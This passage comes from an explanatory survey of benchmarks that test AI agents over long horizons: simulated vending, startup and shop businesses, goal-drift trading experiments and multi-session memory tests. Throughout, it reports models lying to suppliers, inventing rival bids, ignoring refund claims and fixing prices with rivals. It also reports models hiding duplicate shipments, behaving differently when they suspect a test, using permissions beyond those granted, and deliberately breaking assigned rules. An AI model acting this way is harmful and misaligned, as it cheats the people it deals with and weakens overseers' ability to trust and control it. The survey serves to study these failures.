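Price differences of this size do occur. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in 2025, Andon Labs credited its persistence with suppliers and suspected that OpenAI's model had done worse because it was too trusting. Persistent bargaining takes some coherence, since the agent has to remember what it paid last time, but a model can also bargain hard within a single email exchange.

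Dishonesty can also raise profits. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had failed to negotiate the price down to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Opus 5 set its record while inventing rival bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. But a high score doesn't require dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra had the best result in September, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

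A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can trade, cooperate or undercut one another, but each has its own score. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 fixed prices with its rivals, or proposed doing so, in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. Its refusal to collude can't explain why it earned less in the solo test, which had no rivals.

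The agents' notes are more informative about hidden plans than their balances are. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes a standing policy of hiding this from suppliers. The note could persist after the context window was trimmed, but Andon Labs could also read it.

Andon Labs reports that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. So even the models near the top of the table are sometimes wrong about their own business, and they still make money.

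### Agents that suspect a test

Fable 5.2 treated the simulated year as a test. According to 新智元, it recalled from the original paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It interpreted a supplier's closure as a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. Some of this was correct, since Andon Labs has said publicly that suppliers may cheat or close and that customers will demand refunds.

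Fable 5.2 also ran its business timidly. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40 per cent more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs says that reluctance to take risks was only part of the reason for the low score, and that the model's memory was also poor. Nobody has published a comparison with runs in which Fable 5.2 didn't recognise the test, so the effect of its suspicion on the score is unknown.

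Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A slide from Petersson's talk, reproduced by AI Engineer, shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers are only part of the simulation. In other settings, recognising a test can make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

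Anthropic has looked for test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2, which was released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, signs in the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

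Long simulations are especially prone to this problem because they give an agent more clues that it is being tested than a single question does. Over a simulated year, the agent reads thousands of messages from suppliers and customers that another model wrote, in a setting whose design is public. Suspicion can raise or lower the agent's profits, so there is no simple way to correct the scores. If the agent believed it was being graded, its honesty in the simulation is also weaker evidence that it would be honest in a real shop.

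### Better signs of coherence

Daily records of an agent's actions help distinguish coherence from bargaining skill better than the final balance does. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, argues that final results generally reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Three measures from the Vending-Bench work are useful here, though each misses something.

One warning sign is a fall in the rate of tool use. In the original test, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and o3-mini's net worth levelled off and then fell as its activity declined. Andon Labs reports that the leading models in the second version keep up a consistent rate all year. But steady activity doesn't prove that an agent is doing anything useful. Haiku, for example, emailed its supplier every day with escalating threats.

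Backlund and Petersson also recorded how long each agent kept selling. Haiku stopped after eight days on average, or 13 per cent of the run, and Sonnet after 102 days, or 82 per cent. The percentages are more reliable than the days because runs covered different numbers of days. The human player sold goods for 67 days, fewer than Sonnet or o3-mini, but that was the whole session. Bargaining skill barely affects this measure, although an agent that overpays badly enough will run out of money and stop selling.

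An agent's worst run shows how reliable it is. Sonnet broke down in one run and ended with $476, but its average of $2,218 suggests a competent manager. For GPT-6 Astra, the published spread allows a rough check. The spread was $1,074, and it would have been at least $3,000 on any usual measure if even one run had ended near the original $500. So none of Astra's runs collapsed early as Sonnet's did, though the spread might not reveal a breakdown in the final weeks.

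The best models of 2026 have largely stopped derailing on this kind of task. In 2025, it was normal for even the best models to derail within a few simulated months, and people could reasonably cite this as evidence that a lone agent couldn't run a long campaign.

### Startups and online shops

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that mistakes surface later than they do in a vending machine business, where a bad price shows up in the next day's sales. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and meets a payroll that grows with every contract it completes. Working repeatedly for the same client builds trust, which cuts the work on later contracts by up to half. About a third of the contracts come from clients who pay well but secretly enlarge the job after the agent accepts it, so the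 agent almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty.

The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures, and it sees just its last 20 turns. It keeps older information only if it wrote it on a scratchpad, which the harness shows it at every turn. An agent that doesn't write down a bad client's name will probably accept that client's next offer.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Five made a profit on average, and three finished with more than $1 million, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Bad clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies, yet in two-thirds of the runs the notes contained no list of clients to avoid. Half of the models accepted contracts from bad clients more often than they would have by choosing at random.

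The scratchpad result is a correlation, and stronger models may write both better notes and better plans. An agent that never spots the pattern has nothing to write down, so the test measures both memory and detection. It still isolates coherence better than Vending-Bench 2 does, because the agent can't make up for forgetfulness by lying to suppliers or negotiating lower prices.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) simulates an online shop with room for 50 products, which the agent chooses from 98,843 real ones. The agent gets a turn every 12 hours for 365 simulated days. The shop pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders, but refunds and bad reviews arrive much later, so the agent has to connect a complaint with a choice it made weeks earlier. Demand also changes with the seasons, and the agent has to replace products as demand for them falls.

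In 48 runs across eight models and two harnesses, the best combination was Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, which started with RMB 3,000 and finished with an average of RMB 59,460. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged RMB 217,610. A simple program that filled empty slots from the daily market report made RMB 24,480 and beat six of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

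The people also worked harder, making about 8,300 tool calls each, while most agents made between 700 and 2,000. To measure persistence separately from profit, Shi and colleagues take each agent's least active 30-day period and calculate the share of turns in that period that included at least one tool call. People scored 100 per cent, and agents scored between 10.6 and 99.4 per cent. However, the simple program also scored 100 per cent, and Qwen3.7-Max made the highest profit of any agent despite scoring only 22 per cent. The measure detects when an agent stops working, but not whether a busy agent is pursuing a sensible plan.

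Shi and colleagues read the agents' records and distinguished operational coherence from strategic coherence. Operational coherence means continuing to manage the shop, and strategic coherence means serving the long-term objective and revising the plan as evidence comes in. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, although it still had useful options. It took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns.

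Two other runs went wrong because the agents held on to false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, which isn't how the simulation works. It followed this policy consistently, shrinking its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped restocking on day 282, with 83 days to go. It discovered the error only when the simulation continued past day 285. Opus 4.8 had no such clear sign of its error, because its shop kept making sales, though fewer than it could have made.

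On average, agents finished with 53 per cent more in Hermes than in a minimal harness. Hermes provides memory, planning tools and the ability to run code, so the gain can't be credited to memory alone.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | MerchantBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | One vending machine | Startup working for clients | Online shop |
| Memory | Notes and reminders | Last 20 turns and a scratchpad | Summaries; further memory tools in Hermes |
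| Main difficulty | Unreliable suppliers, bargaining | Hidden bad clients, rising payroll | Late complaints, changing demand |
| Starting money | $500 | $200,000 | RMB 3,000 |
| Best average result | $16,484 | $1.27 million | RMB 59,460 |
| Yardstick | $63,000 (estimated good strategy) | Program that takes the best-paid contract | RMB 217,610 (three people) |

These results can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty, because the models and measures differ. One untrained person did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first vending machine simulation, while three untrained people earned more than three times as much as the best agent in MerchantBench. In MerchantBench, a manager does better by trying new products all year, but the agents tended to settle into a routine.

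Other simulations have produced similar results. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a startup for 500 simulated days. The strongest agents write programs to forecast cash and customer losses, but models still have trouble combining planning, adaptation and execution over the whole period. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) sets the behaviour of customers and suppliers by formula so that runs are comparable. It found some learning within a run. Its best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, negotiated lower prices over repeated orders with its suppliers.

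### A year without interruptions

For the agent, a simulated year is one continuous run. A run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours. At 100 tokens a second, the 60 million tokens of a typical Vending-Bench 2 run would take about a week. The simulated world also doesn't change while the agent thinks. In YC-Bench, for example, time advances only when the agent gives the command to advance it. Nobody edits the agent's records overnight, as a museum registrar might when correcting dates in a database.

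The agent loses old messages during the run but always keeps the most recent ones. It never has to start from its notes alone or work out whether an action went through before a crash. These simulations therefore test three of the four abilities the museum's agent needs, but not recovery after an interruption. Real shops run by agents, including some that Andon Labs operates, have no such pause.

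The goal is also easier to keep than in most jobs. In Vending-Bench 2, the instruction to maximise the bank balance is in the system prompt, the fixed text that accompanies every call to the model, so trimming the context doesn't remove it. The balance is a single number that the agent can check at any time. Suppliers and customers may try to exploit the agent, but nobody with authority over it changes the objective during the year, and its work doesn't gradually introduce a different one.

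## Experiments that pull an agent away from its goal

In experiments on goal drift, researchers assign an agent one goal, give it reasons to pursue another, and measure how far its actions depart from the assigned goal. The simulated businesses gave the agent no such competing reasons.

### The trading simulation

Arike and colleagues built the first detailed test of this kind in 2025. The agent manages investments at a fictional fund, Apex Capital. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, which is one step of the test, the agent receives news, growth forecasts and a budget, and then buys and sells stocks. The two goals conflict because the polluting companies grow by roughly 8 to 11 per cent a quarter and the clean ones by less than 2 per cent.

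In one setting, the agent receives messages that push it away from its goal. A pension fund complains that environmental principles are costing retirees money, and news articles describe rivals that dropped such principles and prospered. Colleagues interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, more articles praise the new strategy. No message orders the agent to change its goal. Appeals to its helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

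In another setting, the agent has to change goals by itself. The system prompt tells it to pursue profit until the fund manages $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions. The researchers decide in advance how many quarters this takes, from 2 to 64, but the agent has to look up the total and notice that it has reached $5 billion. Only the ten quarters after the fund reaches that sum count towards the agent's score. The hardest setting adds the hostile messages during those ten quarters.

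Arike and colleagues score two kinds of drift against a baseline run without pressure or earlier holdings:

drift by action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

drift by inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its money into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift by action is 0.2. Negative values count as zero, and the maximum is 1. An agent that buys only clean stocks after the switch but never sells its oil shares has low drift by action but a high ψ.

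The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure alone produced drift by action of 0.51 to 0.93 in agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 in agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agent, in two added sentences, that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other goal removed nearly all of this drift.

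Changing goals was harder, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Haiku kept buying the right stocks, but the longer the phase had lasted, the fewer old ones it sold. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of them longer than 100,000 tokens, and fell slightly short only in selling old holdings under the hardest conditions. This near-perfect record depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, since Sonnet's drift under pressure had exceeded 0.9 with the plain prompt and the profit goal.

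### Why longer histories produced more drift

All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. To find out why, Arike and colleagues changed the history that the agents saw.

One experiment tested whether the system prompt loses influence as more text separates it from the current decision. It replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift scores were much lower than after a real phase, except for Haiku's drift by inaction, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

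Agents might also drift because they copy their own earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most again. The researchers favour the copying explanation but call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

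The test is also indirect. An agent that copies gibberish can't use its trading tools, so the formula gives it the maximum score even though it hasn't adopted the rival goal. The result shows that a history of bad replies can disrupt an agent, much as a history of wrong sums did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but not that agents switch goals by imitation.

The researchers also swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's temporary phase. When Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's temporary phase, it bought some wrong stocks for the first time. Sonnet's written reasoning apparently contained reminders of the real goal that helped whichever model read them. Most of these differences weren't significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

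Imitation would at least explain why pressure had so little effect under the emphatic prompt. An agent that starts by buying the right stocks can stay on course by repeating its earlier actions, but when the phase changes, it has to stop doing what it has done for up to 64 quarters. The museum's agent faces the same difficulty when the museum drops the loan records from the project.

### Newer models and inherited drift

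*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted during 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted. The researchers had made the emphatic prompt more explicit, but GPT-4o mini received the same prompt, so the wording can't account for the difference.

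Each new model then took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. The system prompt still contained the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The thinking versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini typically identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

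When the inherited history included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most other models named the right goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old stocks, even though their instructions were to reallocate existing investments too.

Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Only Qwen3 drifted notably after taking over under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. But drift in this simulation means treating the sickest patients first, and critical patients have a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. A low drift score therefore means the agent obeyed the prompt, which many people would not want here.

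The 2025 finding that every model drifts from its goal no longer holds for direct pressure. Models' tendency to continue whatever behaviour is in their history has lasted longer, and late-2026 models show a related weakness. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave models a session in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it and tell its team. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent when nothing was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon scored 98 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64 per cent.

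Failing to correct someone else's cheating is different from adopting a new goal, and the models ran at their lightest reasoning setting, which may have hurt their performance. Still, when several copies of a model share one log, replacing a copy that has gone wrong may not help if the replacement reads everything the first copy wrote. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that a stronger coding model taking over from a weaker one recovers quality best when the harness removes the weaker model's history. In a long project, though, removing the history also removes facts that the next session needs.

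### The same task given whole or in pieces

An agent can also go wrong when everyone involved wants the same thing. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, a boy preparing for a snowball fight can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The model learns only later that two melt every 15 minutes. He needs five hours, but a model that answers before learning this will probably say three.

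Laban and Hayashi ran ten conversations for each combination of model, instruction and format, more than 200,000 in all. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. When models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95 per cent of their original score, so rewording the instruction did little to lower scores.

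To separate lower ability from lower reliability, they compared the repeated runs of each instruction:

aptitude = the score at the 90th percentile

unreliability = the score at the 90th percentile − the score at the 10th percentile

When models received an instruction in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. A model could still do nearly as well in a good run, but good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on their own mistaken attempts. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the whole instruction and 59 with the pieces. A final message restating everything raised the lower score only to 77, so seeing all the information together did not fully undo the earlier guesses.

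Newer models show the same effect. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in early 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the test on them and found an average loss of 33 per cent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming.

The split between ability and reliability has replicated less consistently and depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same two measures to ten models answering questions. When a request was spread over several messages and the models could retrieve documents, their best runs remained good but their results became less reliable, as in the 2025 study. Without documents, their best runs got worse and their reliability did not change.

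Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models misunderstood what the user wanted rather than lost any ability. People who give an agent weeks of work will nearly always explain what they want in stages, so it matters whether a model loses an early request or misreads it.

### Forgetting, reinterpreting and overriding a goal

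Suppose in its third week the museum's agent publishes 500 entries that the registrar hasn't approved. It may have forgotten the rule, because a summary left it out or because the model no longer takes it into account. It may have reinterpreted the rule, reasoning that the registrar's approval of an earlier batch covers similar entries. Or it may understand the rule but have decided that the director's later email asking for the website to be ready by Friday takes priority.

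The public sees the same 500 entries in each case, but the museum needs a different remedy for each cause. It should store a forgotten rule somewhere safe, spell out a misread one, and, if the agent deferred to the director, tell it whose instructions come first. The agent may be right to defer, since directors usually outrank registrars. Researchers don't always distinguish these causes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, uses "catastrophic forgetting" both for web agents that lose a constraint and for those that stop enforcing it.

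An experimenter can distinguish the causes by changing one thing and running the agent again. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the experiment | Goal forgotten | Goal reinterpreted | Goal overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the goal in the same words | Drift stops | Drift continues | Drift continues |
| Spell out the disputed case | Drift stops | Drift stops | Drift continues |
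| State whose instructions come first | Drift continues | Drift continues | Drift stops, unless the agent is following a value of its own |
| Swap the assigned goal and the rival goal | Similar drift both ways | Depends on the wording | Drift mostly one way |

The emphatic prompt in the 2025 trading test worked, but by this standard the test doesn't show why. The prompt's two sentences repeated the goal, clarified it and ranked it above the alternative, so we can't tell which of these helped.

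At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues also asked the agent to state its goal. Sonnet always gave the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini usually gave a different one in the hardest setting. An agent that answered wrongly may have forgotten the goal or reinterpreted it. Answering correctly shows that the agent could still identify its goal when asked, but not that it was using the goal when it traded.

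Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to distinguish between an agent losing its intention and applying it to the wrong object. The agent played simple games, with its plan in a store outside the model. When Arjmandi removed the store, the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0 to 100 per cent, while errors about the object stayed at zero. But the score compared the agent with a plan it could no longer see, so a high rate of abandonment is hardly surprising. The figure also comes from only two runs, and the agent never completed a level in any version of the experiment. The idea of measuring the two failures separately is more useful than the result.

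Menon and colleagues came closest to running the whole set of comparisons on the same models. When they added a sentence saying that the budget included existing investments, GPT-5-mini went from following its goal imperfectly after a takeover to following it consistently, so it had probably misread the goal before. The added sentence made little difference to the other models.

The researchers also tested directly which instructions the models prioritize, by following the system prompt with a user message that demanded the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and the standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user. In another test, Gemini changed goals at once when the researchers edited its system prompt midway, so it does respond to that prompt and seems to have given the user's message priority here. Obeying the system prompt here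 didn't predict resistance to drift. Qwen3 ranked third in this test but was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

The clearest evidence that agents override a goal rather than forget it comes from tests that swap the goal with the one competing against it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one pair of tests, GPT-5 mini's rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. By the ninth request it was breaking this rule in every run, and its messages showed that it did so deliberately. It drifted very little when the rule was to perform the check and the comments contained arguments for speed, a difference that forgetting would not produce.

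In other runs, agents broke a rule without seeing opposing comments or saying that they meant to break it, which Saebo and colleagues attribute to simple failures of ability. Some of the opposing comments were written as official notices, including one worded to take effect immediately. An agent that obeyed such a notice might have been following its own values or deferring to what looked like a newer order, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

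Pursuing a task can also lead an agent to break a rule. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents working with several tools exceeded their permissions, even though permitted routes to the same result existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed at least 90 per cent of their tasks and had drift rates of 43 to 61 per cent. Llama models completed 27 to 63 per cent and had drift rates below 18 per cent. The weaker models may have drifted less partly because they attempted less. The results still give no reason to expect that greater ability alone will make agents respect limits.

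Agents' explanations of their own behaviour don't always show why they acted as they did. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3 wrote that profit was now its sole objective and identified two poor stocks to sell. It then kept them on the grounds that it had no explicit order to sell, although the system prompt had told it to move old investments. It might have forgotten that instruction, read it too narrowly, or continued doing what it had done for 32 quarters and come up with a reason afterwards.

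### Short runs and assigned goals

The trading simulation covers years of simulated time but involves very little work. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second would get through 100,000 tokens in 17 minutes, and the longest of these experiments lasts hours at most. The original goal also stays in the context throughout, so the agents never have to recover it from notes after a reset. Good results in these experiments are necessary but far from sufficient for staying on course over three weeks.

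The choices are also unusually simple. Each stock serves one goal or the other, and the opposing messages arrive constantly. A real agent has several aims that partly conflict, and the pressure on it may be a single reasonable request every few days. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because Sonnet already had a nearly perfect score.

For takeover scenarios, the most important limit of these experiments is that every goal came from a prompt. None of the experiments trained an aim into a model's weights, where it would persist without a prompt, and then tried to draw the model away from it. The coding results even suggest that drift from an assigned goal can be a sign that a model is holding steadily to another aim. GPT-5 mini abandoned its instruction because it kept returning to a concern for security that it had presumably acquired in training.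 If a model had acquired a harmful aim the same way, the trading formula could count its steady pursuit of that aim as drift.

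## Tests of memory across separate sessions

Unlike the agents in the goal-drift experiments, an agent that works for weeks has to recover its goal, and everything else it needs, from what it saved in earlier sessions.

A multi-session test has to end the session, change the world or the user's wishes before the next one, and then require an action that depends on both the saved material and the change. Suppose a customer has an agent book a vegetarian dinner for six in March and mentions in April that two of the group have moved away. When she asks for the same dinner again in May, the agent should book a vegetarian table for four. A long-document test can't show whether an agent can do this. Researchers give a model a long text and ask about something in it. The text doesn't change, the question specifies what to look for, and nothing depends on the answer.

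Older memory tests are much less demanding. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94 per cent of the questions in LoCoMo, a widely used test, draw on at most two earlier conversations. Agents now score close to the maximum on LoCoMo.

### Acting on earlier sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks, each a chain of about seven sessions on average. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products, one per session. A television stand, for example, has to fit the television the agent bought earlier, and the later instructions don't repeat the television's size. In the travel tasks, the agent starts with one person's complete itinerary. Five to eight more people then join one at a time, with requests such as joining Rebecca for a particular dinner or staying in a better-rated hotel than hers.

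The success rate on the travel tasks rounded to zero for every agent. The best combination of model and memory succeeded 20 per cent of the time, averaged over the five kinds of task. Agents did much better at single sessions than at whole chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its full history in context, made 79 per cent of its purchases correctly but completed only 12 per cent of the six-product bundles. If every purchase had the same independent chance of being right, the agent would have completed about 24 per cent (0.79⁶). The shortfall suggests that purchases go wrong more often later in the chain, where each one depends on more of the earlier ones. He and colleagues did find that success declined as the chain went on.

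Forgetting explains only part of this. Some agents had the whole history in context, word for word, and still failed every travel task, probably because each session involves a 30-slot itinerary with many linked constraints. External memory helped mainly where the history was very long. In web searches that produced more than 120,000 tokens, agents with the full history in context succeeded 4 per cent of the time on average, while agents that searched a store of past material succeeded 19 per cent. The models were also small or dated from 2025. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which satisfied at most 4 per cent of the travellers' constraints, whichever kind of memory it had.

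Agents do better at ordinary service work. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks in which a simulated customer returns to make reservations or place orders, sometimes with new preferences or contradictory requests. Human role-players produced the earlier sessions. An agent succeeds only if the final database is correct, its reply satisfies the customer and it has called the right tools in the right order. Five models tried every task three times. The most consistent, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded at least once on 78 per cent of the tasks but all three times on only 48 per cent.

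In most failures, the agent didn't make tool calls that it should have made. Nearly all the tools it skipped most often were for looking up information, such as a customer's membership status. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents treat the record of earlier sessions as a reliable description of the present. For example, an agent that saw in March that a customer was a gold member assumes in May that she still is.

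This explanation is plausible, though an agent might also skip checks because it is generally careless, regardless of old sessions. The scoring is strict, since an agent that skips the check fails even if the customer is still a gold member and gets the right booking. That seems fair for work that lasts weeks, because an agent that never checks will eventually rely on something that has changed.

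### Months of changing information

Memora, a benchmark by Uddin and colleagues, simulates ten people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. A quarter contains about 2,000 sessions and nearly 1,200 changes to what the assistant should remember. More than a third of these changes revise or cancel information it already had.

The score rewards current facts and penalises outdated ones:

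score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = f / (p + f)

P is the share of the required current facts that appear in the answer, and F is the share of outdated facts that the answer leaves out. The question has p required current facts and f outdated ones. If somebody has moved a deadline, p and f are both 1. An answer with only the new date scores 1, one with both dates scores 0.5, and one with only the old date scores 0.

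On tasks that require remembering, such as compiling a project document, plain language models scored between 17 and 23 out of 100 when given as much of a three-month history as would fit in their context windows. Six systems with external memory scored between 15 and 41 on the same length of history. The best of them, A-Mem, had scored 72 on a single week. On questions that require combining facts, such as how much of a budget is left, no system scored above 11 with three months of history. Recommending films or books was easier, because a model can often guess somebody's taste from a few recent remarks.

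The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, to write their answers, while the plain models included GPT-5.2. Four of the six memory systems still beat every plain model at remembering a quarter's information. But their larger stores also led them to use more outdated facts. The penalty for this lowered their combined score on the three kinds of task by 18 points out of a possible 300 at one week, and by 29.5 points at a quarter. The penalty shrank for the plain models because many facts, both outdated and current, no longer fit in the context window.

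*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent deteriorates over time even though its weights stay the same. Its benchmark, AgingBench, usually runs for 50 sessions and tests the agent's memory at ten points. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from late 2026, with six memory systems.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory by session 50 | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Changed facts answered with an old value |
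|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the agent manages itself | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
| SimpleMem (extracts facts, then searches them) | 0% | 4 points | 6% |
| Running summary | 60% | 24 points | 35% |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | 88% | 23 points | 13% |
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| MemoryOS (layered store with search) | 0% | 22 points | 81% |

Systems that keep everything tend to return outdated values, and systems that repeatedly rewrite a short text lose facts that never changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best against every kind of ageing. But with this model, self-managed notes and SimpleMem come close. GPT-4o mini lost 76 per cent of the facts when it managed its own notes, so models have become far better at managing notes in about two years. Raw-history search improved much less, because a better model can't use a passage that the search doesn't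 return.

The 50 sessions total only about 122,000 tokens, far fewer than three weeks of work would produce. Some tasks, such as counting how often a value had changed, remained hard even with the whole history in context.

Replacing an agent's model can also damage its memory. Zhu and colleagues changed the model at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. Stores of raw passages were unaffected, but a consolidated memory lost up to 64 percentage points more of its facts. A plan that one model records in notes may therefore survive the switch but be lost later, when the new model consolidates those notes.

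### Six ways to miss a changed deadline

Because a wrong answer doesn't show where an agent's memory failed, Zhu and colleagues asked an agent the same questions under three conditions: with its ordinary memory, with a perfect search of its stored memory, and with the correct evidence taken directly from the history. If its accuracy were 50, 70 and 95 per cent respectively, faulty searching would account for 20 points of the lost accuracy, faulty writing to memory for 25, and faulty use of the evidence for the remaining five.

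*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 20 models and 3,065 histories of about 17 sessions each. When the models received the correct memories, they answered 79 to 96 per cent of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memory, open-weight models averaged 48 per cent and proprietary models 57 per cent. The best model, Kimi K3, reached 75 per cent.

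At the museum, for example, the registrar might tell the agent in week one to send 600 records to a printer by Friday of week three. In week two, she might move the deadline to Wednesday.

The agent may never write the change down. For example, the registrar might mention it at the end of a conversation about photographs, and the agent might take notes only on the photographs. In DyadMem, models saved 15 to 18 per cent of the items that annotators thought worth keeping. This is less serious than it sounds, because the annotators listed about 324 items per history. Kimi K3 saved 19 per cent and still answered three-quarters of the questions.

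A vague note is little better than no note. If the agent writes that the printer's deadline has moved forward but omits the date, the note is true but useless on Wednesday morning, unless it prompts the agent to ask the registrar. AgingBench checks memory for the exact value, so it can't distinguish a vague note from a missing one.

Compaction can erase even a precise record. Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A deadline mentioned in conversation is probably at similar risk. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions an agent chose from a summary with those it chose from the full history. Summarizing information distorted its effect on the agent's decisions. The cause could be missing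 facts, a wrong account of progress, or poor use of the information that remained, and the experiment doesn't fully separate these.

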